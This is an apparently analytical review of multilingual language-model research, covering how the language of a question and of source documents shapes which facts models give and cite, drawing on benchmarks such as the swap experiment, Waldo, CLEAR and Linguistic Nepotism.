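The same subtraction over all ten language pairs leaves 367 of GPT-5.2's 1,200 comparisons, or 31%. For the twelve models together, it leaves 18%. The subtraction cancels too much when a model favours the language of the question, because that preference produces real wins in both directions. The true share for GPT-5.2 on the longest haystacks is therefore probably between 31% and 54%, with the name, position and wording deciding most of the rest. For all twelve models, the true share is probably between 18% and 32%.

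Language often doesn't decide which answer wins, but it matters far more than the published 10% ceiling implies. In the experiment, it also competes with strong preferences for some invented names over others, which Kurfalı and Östling had already measured. When two answers are otherwise equally attractive, even a weak language bias would be enough to decide between them.

### Newer models

The closest thing to a replication on models newer than GPT-5.2 is *Where's Waldo?*, a benchmark from October 2026. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They gave each model two Wikipedia articles that disagreed about a fact on the same subject, one in English and the other in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. The disagreements concerned numbers, dates and places as well as people, a much wider range than the job-holders in the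 swap experiment. The models' answers strongly followed the article in the language of the question.

The benchmark cannot show whether the newer models also have a general preference for English. Ki and colleagues took facts that appeared only in the other language's article and had a model write a contradictory version into the English one, so the altered version is always in English. If GPT-5.5 chose the French version more often overall, it might favour French, or the alteration might have made the English article less convincing. Exchanging the languages of the two versions would separate these explanations, but the benchmark varies only the language of the question. It also includes no Russian, German or Turkish, so the bias against Russian, the swap experiment's most consistent finding, remains untested on these models.

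## How the language of the question changes the answer

Östling and Kurfalı asked every question in Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish, and the models tended to pick the statement in the language of the question. A model may also prefer one language whatever the language of the question, as GPT-5.2 does with English, and the two preferences can reinforce or oppose each other.

The algebra for the swap extends to this case. As before, c is the pull towards Chinese over English. Let q be the pull towards whichever language the question is in. The total pull of language towards the Chinese statement is then

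Chinese question: c + q

English question: c − q

German, Russian or Turkish question: c

Suppose a model has a fixed preference for English, so that c is negative. If this preference is stronger than q, the preference for the language of the question, English keeps its advantage even when the user asks in Chinese. If q is stronger, people who ask in Chinese or English tend to get the version in that language, and the fixed preference matters mainly to people who ask in a third language. The five totals add up to 5c because q cancels out, so averaging over question languages hides q.

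### Question language in the swap experiment

The table covers two of the twelve models on the longest haystacks. For each source language, it gives the share of its decisive pairs that the language won when the question was in that language, and the range of shares when the question was in one of the other four.

| Source language | GPT-5.2, same question language | GPT-5.2, other question languages | Command R7B, same question language | Command R7B, other question languages |
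| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 69% | 20–33% | 97% | 13–70% |
| German | 82% | 48–68% | 77% | 14–65% |
| English | 97% | 87–90% | 100% | 31–75% |
| Russian | 67% | 9–20% | 100% | 2–27% |
| Turkish | 70% | 20–28% | 86% | 19–66% |

GPT-5.2 favoured English for every question language. Command R7B mostly favoured the language the question was asked in, although its average over question languages made it look like one of the least biased models in the experiment.

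GPT-5.2 also favors the language of the question, but its preference for English largely hides this. Turkish won an average of 24% of its decisive pairs when the question was in another language and 70% when it was in Turkish, which multiplies its odds of winning by about seven. English already averaged 88.5%, which left little room to rise, but its odds still increased about fourfold, from 8:1 to 32:1.

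The answer GPT-5.2 gives a Chinese speaker therefore depends on the language of the competing source. When the question was in Chinese, Chinese sources won most of their decisive pairs. Against English sources, though, they won only 5 decisive pairs and lost 72 across all five question languages. Even if all 5 wins came from Chinese questions, that would be 5 out of a possible 24.

The other models also show the effect. In 55 of the 60 combinations of model and source language, the source language had its largest share when the question was in that language.

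Russian lost heavily in the averages, but the bias against Russian sources mostly affects people who ask in other languages. Across the twelve models, Russian's mean share was 5% when the question was in another language and 60% when it was in Russian. In eight models, Russian won more than half of its decisive pairs when the question was in Russian. The exceptions were GPT-5-nano and the three Chinese-made models, one of which, Yi-1.5-9B, could rarely find the Russian statement.

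GPT-5-nano chose the Russian statement in 36% of Russian's decisive pairs when the question was in Russian, and in 14% to 19% when it was in English, German or Turkish. These figures, from Östling and Kurfalı's own table, contradict their statement that the question was nearly always in Russian when this model chose the Russian statement. Their description fits Llama-3.1-8B much better. That model chose the Russian statement in 96% of such pairs with Russian questions and in at most 2% with questions in any other language.

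### Earlier evidence from invented documents

Own-language preference also appears in older models. Sharma and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Cohere's Aya 23 on their documents about a fictional festival and a fictional war. The festival documents come in two versions. Each version has some facts that the other lacks, and the two agree on some points but contradict each other on others, such as whether the festival's planet is full of minions or wonders. Each war document favors one of two feuding families.

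Each model received two versions of the documents, one after the other, each in English, German, Chinese, Hindi or Arabic. Each of the 43 questions was also asked in all five languages, giving 43 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 5,375 combinations per model. Every pair of languages appeared in both orders, so a document in the question's language came first as often as it came second.

Sharma and colleagues compared each answer with reference answers that used only one version, to find out which version it came from. On average, 42% of answers came from the documents in the question language and 29.6% from the foreign-language ones. Only 8.6% drew on both, which was what the researchers wanted, and 19.8% matched neither.

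The preference varied with the type of question.

| Type of question | Own-language documents | Foreign-language documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad question about the festival | 57.1% | 25.4% |
| Fact on which the versions disagree | 35.4% | 12.1% |
| Fact that only one version contains | 41.5% | 39.9% |
| Choice between the two versions of a fact | 28.7% | 27.6% |
| Neutral question about the war | 45.2% | 33.7% |
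| Question that favours one side in the war | 43.5% | 36.3% |

When the versions disagreed about a fact, the models followed documents in the language of the question almost three times as often as the others. When only one version contained the fact, its language hardly mattered. The preference also disappeared when the question named both versions and asked the model to choose, although there were only three such questions. This would not help most users much, because someone who has read only one version does not know there is another to ask about.

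When neither version was in the question language, the models favoured English. They took their answer from the English documents 49% of the time, compared with 44% for German, 42% for Chinese, 41% for Hindi and 40% for Arabic. Sharma and colleagues interpret this as a preference for high-resource languages. English's lead is clear, but the differences between Chinese, Hindi and Arabic are about the size of their standard errors, so the evidence for a ranking below English is weak. *Not All Languages are Equal* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) also found that models favoured English when given eight documents in eight languages, each with a different answer.

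Sharma and colleagues also tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, using only English and Chinese documents. They report that the model preferred the English documents whatever the language of the question. The gap was 19 to 29 percentage points when the question was in English, German, Arabic or Hindi, but only 2.5 points (44.1% to 41.6%) when it was in Chinese.

### Missing facts and conflicting facts

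*Faux Polyglot* suggested that when documents contradict each other, models mainly favor the ones written in the language of the question. The Waldo benchmark by Ki and colleagues tests this with newer models and real Wikipedia articles.

Wikipedia's language editions have separate communities of editors, and their articles on the same subject often contain different facts. Ki and colleagues searched the edit histories of the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali editions since January 2020 for added facts that were missing from the English article. They used GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, to help select the edits. Only about 0.3% of the edits passed the filters, yielding 11,888 questions, each in English and in the language of the other edition.

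Each model gets the question with both editions' articles, in random order. The English article either lacks the fact (the knowledge gap condition) or contains a contradictory version inserted by GPT-5.6 Terra (the knowledge conflict condition). The researchers keep the articles the same, change the language of the question, and count how often the answer agrees with the non-English article.

The question language could also affect the answer by bringing up a different stored belief. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts between such beliefs and documents in several languages. Ki and colleagues tried to keep stored beliefs out of their results by testing each model only on questions about facts from after its knowledge cutoff, and only those it answered wrong in both languages without the articles. This left 5,129 questions for GPT-4o and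 968 for GPT-5.5.

The percentages in the table show how often each model gave the fact from the non-English article. Each is an average over the five language pairs, calculated from Ki and colleagues' results for each pair.

| Model | Gap, asked in that article's language | Gap, asked in English | Conflict, asked in that article's language | Conflict, asked in English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
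| Llama-3.1 8B | 94% | 78% | 82% | 13% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 86% | 74% | 69% | 16% |
| Aya-Expanse 8B | 70% | 52% | 63% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 92% | 70% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 95% | 80% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 96% | 76% | 27% |
| Grok-4.3 | 99% | 97% | 82% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 98% | 90% | 21% |

When the English article merely lacked the fact, the five larger models nearly always found it in the other article, even when the question was in English. GPT-5.5 did so 98% of the time. The three small models did 12 to 18 percentage points worse with English questions, so they had some difficulty using the other language even without a conflict.

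When the English article contradicted the foreign one, every model changed its answers with the language of the question, by an average of 55.7 points. The larger models had taken the same facts from the foreign article in the gap condition, so they could read both versions and were choosing between them. Newer models are no less affected. GPT-5.5 has the smallest difference in the table when a fact is missing, but one of the largest, 68 points, when the articles conflict.

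All twelve French percentages published for the three small models are multiples of 1/83, so they probably come from only 83 questions. But even in a sample that small, a difference of 50 points would be too large to be due to chance.

### Two users and the same two articles

One question asks when Ruud van Nistelrooy became interim manager of Manchester United after the club dismissed Erik ten Hag. The Chinese article gives October 2024 and adds that the team then beat Leicester City 5–2 in the League Cup. The altered English article dates ten Hag's dismissal to 28 September 2024.

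Suppose two people ask GPT-4.1 this question, one in Chinese and one in English, and the system gives the model both articles each time. The model's training ended before these events, so it has to rely on the articles. If it treats this question like most others in the Chinese set, it will tell the Chinese speaker that van Nistelrooy took over in October and the English speaker that he took over in September. Neither will learn that the articles disagree. The English speaker will get the wrong month, even though the right one was in the model's context.

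A lower limit on how often this happens follows from the results for Chinese. GPT-4.1 gave the Chinese article's fact for 90.9% of the questions in Chinese and 21.6% of the same questions in English. Even if it gave that fact in both languages as often as these figures allow, at least

90.9% − 21.6% = 69.3%

of the questions gave the Chinese article's fact to the Chinese speaker only.

Averaged over the eight models, the difference between question languages was 65 points for Chinese, 58 for Japanese, 57 for Bengali, 55 for Korean and 44 for French. These differences do not correspond to how much text each language has. Bengali has by far the smallest Wikipedia of the five, yet its result is close to those for Japanese and Korean.

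Citations changed along with the answers. In the conflict condition, GPT-5.5 cited the non-English article for 90% of questions asked in that article's language and 20% of questions asked in English. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) also found that models tend to cite documents in the language of the question, even when that language is not English.

Ki and colleagues argue that a model should report a conflict it cannot resolve, but their prompt asks for a one-sentence answer and a citation of the most relevant document. This leaves little room for a second version and probably reduces the number of answers that mention both, so the models may look more one-sided than they would with other instructions. The prompt cannot explain, however, why the models' choice of version follows the language of the question.

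### Whether English keeps an advantage of its own

The main Waldo experiment cannot show whether models also favour English in general, because the altered fact is always in the English article. Ki and colleagues also ran a control experiment in which they swapped the two facts, putting the original in the English article and the altered version in the other.

The next table combines the two arrangements, averaged over all eight models. It shows how often the models gave the original fact.

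| Location of the original fact | Asked in the language of that article | Asked in the language of the other article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-English article | 76% | 21% |
| English article | 77% | 23% |

The models show little general preference for English. Overall, they choose the original fact only one or two points more often when it appears in the English article than when it appears in the non-English one. The three small models favour English by 4 to 13 points, but the five larger ones all slightly favour the other language. In this benchmark, the larger models favour the article written in the language of the question and give English no extra weight.

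In another control, both articles stated the same fact. All the larger models gave that fact at least 98% of the time in either question language, so neither the questions nor the articles were harder to understand in one language than in the other. The effect also persisted in a more realistic test on 100 questions, in which Ki and colleagues added four web search documents, two in each language. When the two articles conflicted, GPT-5.5 gave the non-English article's fact for 85% of the questions asked in that article's language and 17% of those asked in English.

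These results are hard to reconcile with the swap experiment, where GPT-5.2 almost always chose English over Chinese, even though a fifth of the questions were in Chinese. In Waldo, GPT-5.5 gave the Chinese article's fact for 87.5% of Chinese questions. The difference is more likely to come from the design of the experiments than from a change OpenAI made between the two versions, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are older than GPT-5.2, also followed the question language in Waldo.

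Several differences in design might matter. Waldo uses articles written by Wikipedia editors in each language, whereas the Chinese texts in the swap experiment are machine translations of English news. Each Waldo article is also about the subject of the question, while the swap experiment hides a single sentence in an article about something else. The swap experiment also keeps its invented names in Latin letters, even in Chinese text, so the name in a Chinese question about Cinderfax matches the English article as well as the Chinese one. A Chinese question about van Nistelrooy would normally use the Chinese form of his name, which matches only the Chinese article. Testing GPT-5.2 on Waldo, or GPT-5.5 on the swap experiment, would show how much of the disagreement is due to the models.

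Llama-3.1-8B is the only model in both experiments. In Waldo it strongly followed the question language. In the swap experiment it did the same for Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, which won 86% to 98% of their decisive pairs when the question was in the same language. English won only 58% with English questions. So the two experiments agree fairly well on this model, and they conflict mainly on OpenAI's strongest models.

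### When following the question language helps the user

There are good reasons to prefer a source in the user's language. The user can check it more easily. *MLAIRE* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating multilingual search, cites studies of working search engines whose users preferred results in the language of their query, and treats this preference as legitimate. In the paper's own tests, models answered non-English questions more accurately, and more often in the right language, when given a passage in the question's language instead of an English passage with the same meaning.

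That argument works for passages with the same meaning, because a user loses nothing when the model relies on the article they can read. When the articles conflict, relying on that one hides the other version. The models also don't need a source in the user's language to answer in that language. In Waldo's gap condition, they took facts from foreign articles and still answered in the question language more than 90% of the time. They could have reported the foreign version of a disputed fact too, alongside the version from the article the user can read.

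## When a document contradicts what the model already holds

When a fact is invented, a model can rely only on its documents. On real subjects, it usually has a stored answer already, which can vary with the language of the question. The same document may therefore contradict the model's stored answer in one language and agree with it in another.

### One fact, several stored answers

In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) asked, without supplying documents, for facts that Wikipedia covers in all thirteen languages they tested. Direct answers were right for 66.5% of the English questions, 50.2% of the Russian ones and 37.3% of the Chinese ones.

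A model may hold a fact even when it answers wrongly in one language. When the model translated Japanese questions into English, answered them and translated the answers back, its accuracy rose from 39.3% to 67.2%. Part of this gain came from the extra reasoning, since reasoning in Japanese before answering gave 52.6%. For Chinese questions, reasoning explains nearly all of the gain, since accuracy was 53.4% after reasoning in Chinese and 54.3% after translation through English.

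Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, traced one such failure inside Llama 2, an older model. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and the researchers converted the state of each layer into its most probable words. When the model was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its middle layers produced "Ottawa" in English, but it answered with the Chinese word for Toronto. Both models in the study tended to find an answer in the middle layers, in a form that depended little on the question language, and then convert it into that language in the last few layers, which is the step that failed in the Canadian example.

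In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge 1,500 claims as true or false in eight languages to find out how much of the gap between languages comes from missing knowledge. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Llama-3B scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate true claims from false ones using the model's internal activations. The probe scored 0.871 on the Arabic claims, so the model contained information that its answers did not express. English led by an average of 0.046 across all the models. Ahmad and colleagues attribute 0.026 of this to knowledge the models did not encode outside English and 0.021 to knowledge they encoded but did not express (the figures are rounded).

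A probe can pick up information that the model itself has no way of using, so they also tried to make the models express it. At up to three layers, they changed the list of numbers h that represents an Arabic claim to

h′ = (h − m_Arabic) R + m_English

where each m is the average for claims in that language and R is a rotation that brings the Arabic claims as close as possible to their English counterparts. Shifting and rotating leave the distances between claims unchanged, so neither can add knowledge about which claims are true. Llama-3B's score in Arabic still rose to 0.841. Across models and languages, the method closed 75% of the gap, so failures of expression may matter more than the probes suggest.

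Some facts are harder to transfer between languages because only one language has much text about them. *ECLeKTic* (2025) tests models on facts about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of the benchmark's languages. The best model in the original test, Gemini 2.0 Pro, answered 41.3% of the examples correctly both in the article's language and in another. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, compared twenty models and found that this kind of transfer had clearly improved over time, but that larger model size helped less than they expected.

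### One document against a stored answer

Zhao and colleagues built a framework called CLEAR to test how a model's stored answers interact with documents in different languages. It uses 898 questions from PopQA, which ask for the name of a person, place or thing, and 1,000 from StrategyQA, which are yes-or-no questions that take some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the questions and documents, and people checked the translations. The ten languages are English, German, French, Afrikaans, Icelandic, Swahili, Turkish, Chinese, Japanese and Bengali.

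In the first of four tasks, each of six models answers every question in every language without documents, which establishes its stored answers. The second task adds a document that contradicts the stored answer and is in the same language as the question. The third does the same with a document in a different language, and the fourth supplies two contradictory documents, each in a different language.

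Zhao and colleagues use two measures for the tasks with one document:

stubborn rate = P(final answer right | stored answer right, document false)

persuasion rate = P(final answer right | stored answer wrong, document true)

A model that always copied the document would have a stubborn rate of 0% and a persuasion rate of 100%, and a model that ignored documents would have the reverse. A model that could tell true documents from false ones would score high on both.

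With documents in the question language, the average stubborn rate on PopQA was 13.4% and the average persuasion rate was 81.0%, so the models mostly copied the documents. A model that could correctly name a book's author, for example, usually changed its answer when a document named someone else. But the prompt told the models to answer from the context, so these rates partly measure how well the models follow instructions. A model might repeat a document's false claim only because the prompt asked for what the document said.

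On StrategyQA the average stubborn rate was 28.4%, about twice the PopQA rate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models hold on to their answers more firmly when a question requires reasoning. That may be right, but other differences between the two datasets could also contribute to the gap. The PopQA documents draw on Wikipedia, while a language model wrote the StrategyQA ones. StrategyQA questions also have yes-or-no answers, which are easier to get right by chance than the names PopQA asks for.

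### Two documents and a stored answer

In the fourth task, one document supports the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers compare questions in the true document's language with questions in the false document's language, and sort the results into four groups labelled TT, TF, FT and FF. In the results caption, the letters stand for whether each document is true or false, but in the text they stand for whether the model's stored answer is right in each language.

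Only the definition in the text fits the results. If the letters described the documents, both documents in the FF group would be false, yet GPT-4o-mini still answers correctly up to 50.1% of the time. Both documents in the TT group would be true, so changing only the question language should not lower accuracy from 66.0% to 29.1%. The next table therefore uses the text's definition. It covers PopQA, and its last two columns average the published results for the six models.

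| Stored answer is right in | GPT-4o-mini, asked in true document's language | GPT-4o-mini, asked in false document's language | Six models, true document's language | Six models, false document's language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both languages | 66.0% | 29.1% | 73.2% | 39.1% |
| True document's language only | 66.4% | 19.8% | 72.0% | 27.8% |
| False document's language only | 59.5% | 22.3% | 64.5% | 31.0% |
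| Neither language | 50.1% | 11.9% | 59.4% | 16.9% |

The first row covers questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer correctly in both languages without any documents. When it was given one document that confirmed the answer and one that was false, it still answered wrongly most of the time if the question was in the false document's language.

The same own-language preference appears with invented facts, and here it has a larger effect than stored knowledge. Changing the question language moves the six-model average by 34 points when the models know the answer in both languages and by 43 when they know it in neither. Knowing the answer in both languages rather than neither moves it by 14 or 22 points, depending on the question language. Those figures may overstate the effect of stored knowledge, because questions that a model can answer in both languages are probably easier in other ways too.

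Which of the two languages the model knows the answer in matters less. Models were 3 to 8 points more accurate when they knew the answer only in the question language than when they knew it only in the other language. When the question was in the false document's language, models that knew the answer only in the other language were still 11 points more accurate than when they didn't know it at all. This fits the evidence that models hold knowledge they cannot always express in the language of the question.

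On StrategyQA, stored knowledge has about as much influence as the question language, or slightly more. Having the answer stored in both languages instead of neither adds 26 to 32 points, and asking in the true document's language adds 23 to 28.

### Resources, script and kinship

Zhao and colleagues mainly argue that which languages make a document most persuasive to a model depends on the kind of question. On reasoning questions, they argue, documents in high-resource languages are the most persuasive. On questions about names, they argue that documents are more persuasive in languages that are related to the language of the names or share its script, so a Swahili or Icelandic document should correct a model better than a Chinese one.

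The table averages their results over the six models. The stubborn and persuasion rates are for documents in the same language as the question.

| Language | PopQA, stored answer right | PopQA, stubborn | PopQA, persuaded | StrategyQA, stored answer right | StrategyQA, stubborn | StrategyQA, persuaded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 46.8% | 13.7% | 81.3% | 68.2% | 30.7% | 86.3% |
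| German | 43.6% | 13.4% | 81.0% | 61.9% | 30.3% | 86.8% |
| French | 42.7% | 12.8% | 80.5% | 63.5% | 29.9% | 86.5% |
| Afrikaans | 39.1% | 10.7% | 83.2% | 57.1% | 29.7% | 85.7% |
| Turkish | 36.1% | 13.2% | 81.5% | 58.6% | 25.1% | 86.8% |
| Swahili | 31.0% | 11.1% | 77.7% | 55.7% | 28.2% | 81.1% |
| Icelandic | 30.7% | 14.3% | 79.3% | 54.4% | 30.5% | 82.5% |
| Chinese | 28.2% | 16.4% | 83.0% | 61.8% | 28.3% | 85.7% |
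| Japanese | 27.6% | 15.3% | 82.4% | 60.8% | 26.0% | 87.6% |
| Bengali | 21.1% | 12.4% | 78.5% | 57.5% | 25.9% | 85.5% |

The persuasion rates on PopQA span only 5.5 points, and their order contradicts the claim because Chinese and Japanese documents correct more errors than Swahili and Icelandic ones. On StrategyQA, the stubborn rate for Icelandic is almost as high as for English and higher than for Chinese or Japanese. The differences between models are far larger than those between languages. Averaged over the ten languages, the stubborn rate on StrategyQA is 46% for Qwen3-80B and 16% for Aya-Expanse-8B.

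Zhao and colleagues make the claim about documents in a different language from the question, where the pattern could be stronger. But they argue largely by comparing each language's persuasion rate on PopQA with its rate on StrategyQA, which can mislead. When Aya-Expanse-8B was given documents in the same language as the question, Chinese documents corrected many more of its errors about names than Swahili ones did. Yet the comparison makes Swahili look relatively good at correcting names, because its rate is higher on PopQA than on StrategyQA (70.3% against 66.5%), and Chinese relatively bad, because its rate is lower on PopQA (85.5% against 93.3%).

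Zhao and colleagues also classify Bengali inconsistently. They call it a lower-resource language when they discuss stubbornness, but a high-resource language when they explain why Chinese, Japanese and Bengali documents are persuasive on reasoning questions. Most counts of available text would put Bengali well below Chinese and Japanese. If it is lower-resource, the persuasiveness of Bengali documents on reasoning questions is evidence against the claim that a language's resources determine how persuasive its documents are on those questions.

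The stored answers fit the claim much better than the persuasion rates do. On PopQA, each of the seven Latin-script languages has a higher average than any of the three in other scripts, even though Swahili and Icelandic have far less text than Chinese. On StrategyQA, Chinese and Japanese rank above Afrikaans, Turkish, Swahili and Icelandic, roughly as their resources would predict. But the PopQA pattern varies by model. GPT-4o-mini answered 41.0% of the questions correctly in Icelandic and 27.6% in Chinese, while Qwen3-8B answered 14.0% and 23.9% correctly.

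Script also seems to matter more for stored names than how closely the languages are related. Bengali, a distant relative of English, has the lowest score, while Turkish and Swahili, which are unrelated to English but share its script, score higher. A model may not connect a name in one script with the same name in another, and *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models rarely recall a fact consistently across languages when they fail to match the names in it. Relatedness may still matter, since *LiveCLKTBench* (2026) finds that knowledge transfer depends strongly on linguistic distance. It also finds that transfer often works better in one direction than in the other.

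CLEAR gives good evidence that whether a model can answer correctly depends on the language and the kind of question, but much weaker evidence that these factors also determine which documents change its answer.

### State media in the training data

A model's stored knowledge can also differ between languages because texts in those languages describe the same subject differently. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated this in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, May 2026), with six studies of government-controlled media, five of them about China.

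UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web They Learn From* begins with CulturaX, an open training set derived mainly from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared enough five-word sequences with state-scripted news or with Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app, to count as a match. This is about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the match rate was as high as 24%. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so removing official websites from a training set would not remove most of this text.

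The developers of commercial models might have filtered out text from state media. To check, the researchers gave several models the first half of distinctive phrases from that text. The models completed 3% to 10% of them, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages, so they had probably seen the state media text in training.

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, whose original training data included little Chinese state media, on 6,400 state-scripted articles. When asked in Chinese about China's politics, the retrained model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. Training on other state media had a smaller effect, and training on general Chinese text had the smallest, so the result did not come merely from training on more Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026)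 reports in the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that a version trained on 64,000 such articles described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

In the next two studies, commercial models answered the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if language made no difference. The figure was close to 50% for questions unrelated to China, so the model was not simply more positive in Chinese. Osmonbekov reports shares of 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

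The last study compared answers in English with answers in the main language of 37 countries. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government. Messing, one of the study's authors, repeated the audits on current models because the originals dated from 2023 and 2024. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and how much more favourable local-language answers were was −0.89. All the current models he tested were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable in both languages, so the difference between two languages is a poor measure of a model's overall slant. English is a convenient baseline, but it isn't neutral either.

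The evidence for each step is good, but the complete chain from state media to commercial chatbots remains an inference. The companies do not publish their training data, so outside researchers cannot remove the state media from GPT-4o's data and retrain it. The experiment on Llama 2 probably exaggerates the effect, because recently added documents influence a model more, as Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* cautions. The comparison of countries is a correlation, and countries with a less free press may differ in other relevant ways, such as how much text their languages have online. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

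### Question language and source language

The audits of commercial models measure how the question language affects answers drawn from stored knowledge. The models received no documents, so own-language preference cannot explain the result. The audits also don't measure source-language bias, which would require the same information in two languages.

In their experiment on Llama 2, Waight and colleagues trained the model on additional articles, all in Chinese, and then varied the language of the questions. Answers became more favourable to China, most strongly in Chinese but also in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems. What a model learns from Chinese text can therefore affect someone who never uses Chinese. To isolate the effect of the source language, the researchers would have to train a second copy of the model on translations of the same articles and compare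 the two.

In a search product, stored knowledge and own-language preference can combine. Suppose a user asks in Chinese about a Chinese government policy, and the search returns a favourable report in Chinese and a critical one in English. Both effects would favour the Chinese report. If the user asks in English, own-language preference would favour the critical report, and stored knowledge would favour the government less. If the two answers differed, the difference alone would not show which effect caused it. In CLEAR's two-document test, the question language mattered more than stored knowledge when the answer was a name, but the two mattered about equally when the question required reasoning. Whether a government is democratic is more like a reasoning question, so on political subjects a model's stored view may have more influence over which report it follows.

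## Which sources a model cites

A reader who checks a model's answer will probably open only the documents it cites, so citations affect which publications get read. In the Waldo benchmark by Ki and colleagues, GPT-5.5's citations changed with the question language almost as much as its answers did. But the two articles there contradicted each other, so the model had a reason not to cite one of them. *Linguistic Nepotism*, an earlier paper with the same first author, tests whether language affects citations when there is no contradiction.

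### Translating the supporting document

Suppose a user asks how fingerprint unlocking works on phones, and the model has four English documents, one of which supports one sentence in its answer. If a Swahili translation replaces that document while the other three stay in English, the translation still supports the sentence, so the model should still cite it.

The researchers took 270 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with an average of 3.5 relevant English documents each. They used Google Translate to translate the documents into eight other languages. OpenAI's o3 then wrote a short English report on each question from the English documents, with a citation after each sentence.

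Because o3 can cite the wrong document, the researchers filtered its sentences in two steps. First, three other models each picked the document that best supported a given sentence, and the researchers kept the sentence only if at least two picked the one o3 had cited. About 90% passed. A classifier then checked whether the cited document implied the sentence, and 96% of the remaining sentences passed, leaving 792. Six people also rated how well the cited documents supported a sample of 60 sentences. Those that had passed the filter averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 2.49 for those that had not.

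Each tested model received the question, the numbered documents and one of the 792 sentences, followed by an opening square bracket. The next token should be the number of the supporting document. Citation accuracy for language L is the share of sentences for which it is:

Acc(L) = (1/n) × Σ 1[ĉ_i(L) = c_i]

Here n is the number of sentences, c_i is the correct document number for sentence i, and ĉ_i(L) is the model's most probable next token when the supporting document is in language L. The term in the sum is 1 when the two match and 0 when they do not. The accuracy gap is

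Δ(L) = Acc(L) − Acc(English)

and a negative gap means that the model cites the English version more reliably.

### English documents are cited most accurately

The gap was negative for all six open-weight models in all eight languages. Of these 48 drops, only the one for Llama-3.1-8B in French was not statistically significant. The table shows citation accuracy for one large model and one small one, and the average gap for all six.

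| Language of the supporting document | Llama-3.3-70B | Aya 23 8B | Average gap, six models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 85.9% | 60.0% | – |
| Spanish | 76.0% | 49.1% | −8.1 points |
| French | 77.4% | 48.5% | −8.8 |
| Russian | 74.5% | 48.1% | −9.7 |
| Chinese | 74.1% | 46.3% | −11.1 |
| Korean | 69.2% | 42.2% | −12.4 |
| Arabic | 67.3% | 43.2% | −12.8 |
| Bengali | 68.8% | 27.2% | −18.0 |
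| Swahili | 67.3% | 22.4% | −23.9 |

The two languages with the least text have the largest gaps. Aya 23 officially supports neither, which helps explain its very low scores. But Qwen-3 8B officially supports Swahili, and its accuracy still fell from 62.6% to 30.4%.

Position matters too. In every model, the average gap was largest when the supporting document was neither first nor last in the input.

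The same advantage appeared when the researchers masked parts of the input to estimate which sentences in the documents had most influenced the model's text. The most influential sentence came from the supporting document most often when that document was in English. The advantage also appeared when Llama-3.3-70B wrote whole reports from search results. Its citations fully supported 34% of the sentences that needed a citation when all the documents were in English, 28% when the Chinese documents stayed in Chinese, and 13% when the Persian ones stayed in Persian.

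Some wrong predictions in the main test might not have been document numbers, so the researchers repeated it with only valid numbers allowed. English kept its lead everywhere, but something seems to have gone wrong in this check. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in English fell from 85.9% to 51.0%. Ruling out invalid tokens cannot turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, so something else about the test must have changed.

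### Preference or weaker comprehension

Llama-3.3-70B's drop of 18.6 points in Swahili could come from a preference for English sources or from poor comprehension of the Swahili document.

One of the paper's additional experiments helps to separate the two. All the documents were in the same language, while the question and the sentence stayed in English. With every document in Swahili, Llama-3.3-70B had an accuracy of 76.3%, 9.6 points below its English score. A preference for English documents cannot explain this gap, because no document was in English. The other 9.0 points of the drop appeared only when the competing documents were in English.

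The next table makes the same comparison for all six models, using averages calculated from the published results.

| Language | Gap when the other documents are English | Gap when all documents are in this language | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 8.1 points | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |
| French | 8.8 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Russian | 9.7 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| Chinese | 11.1 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| Korean | 12.4 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
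| Arabic | 12.8 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| Bengali | 18.0 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Swahili | 23.9 | 16.9 | 7.0 |

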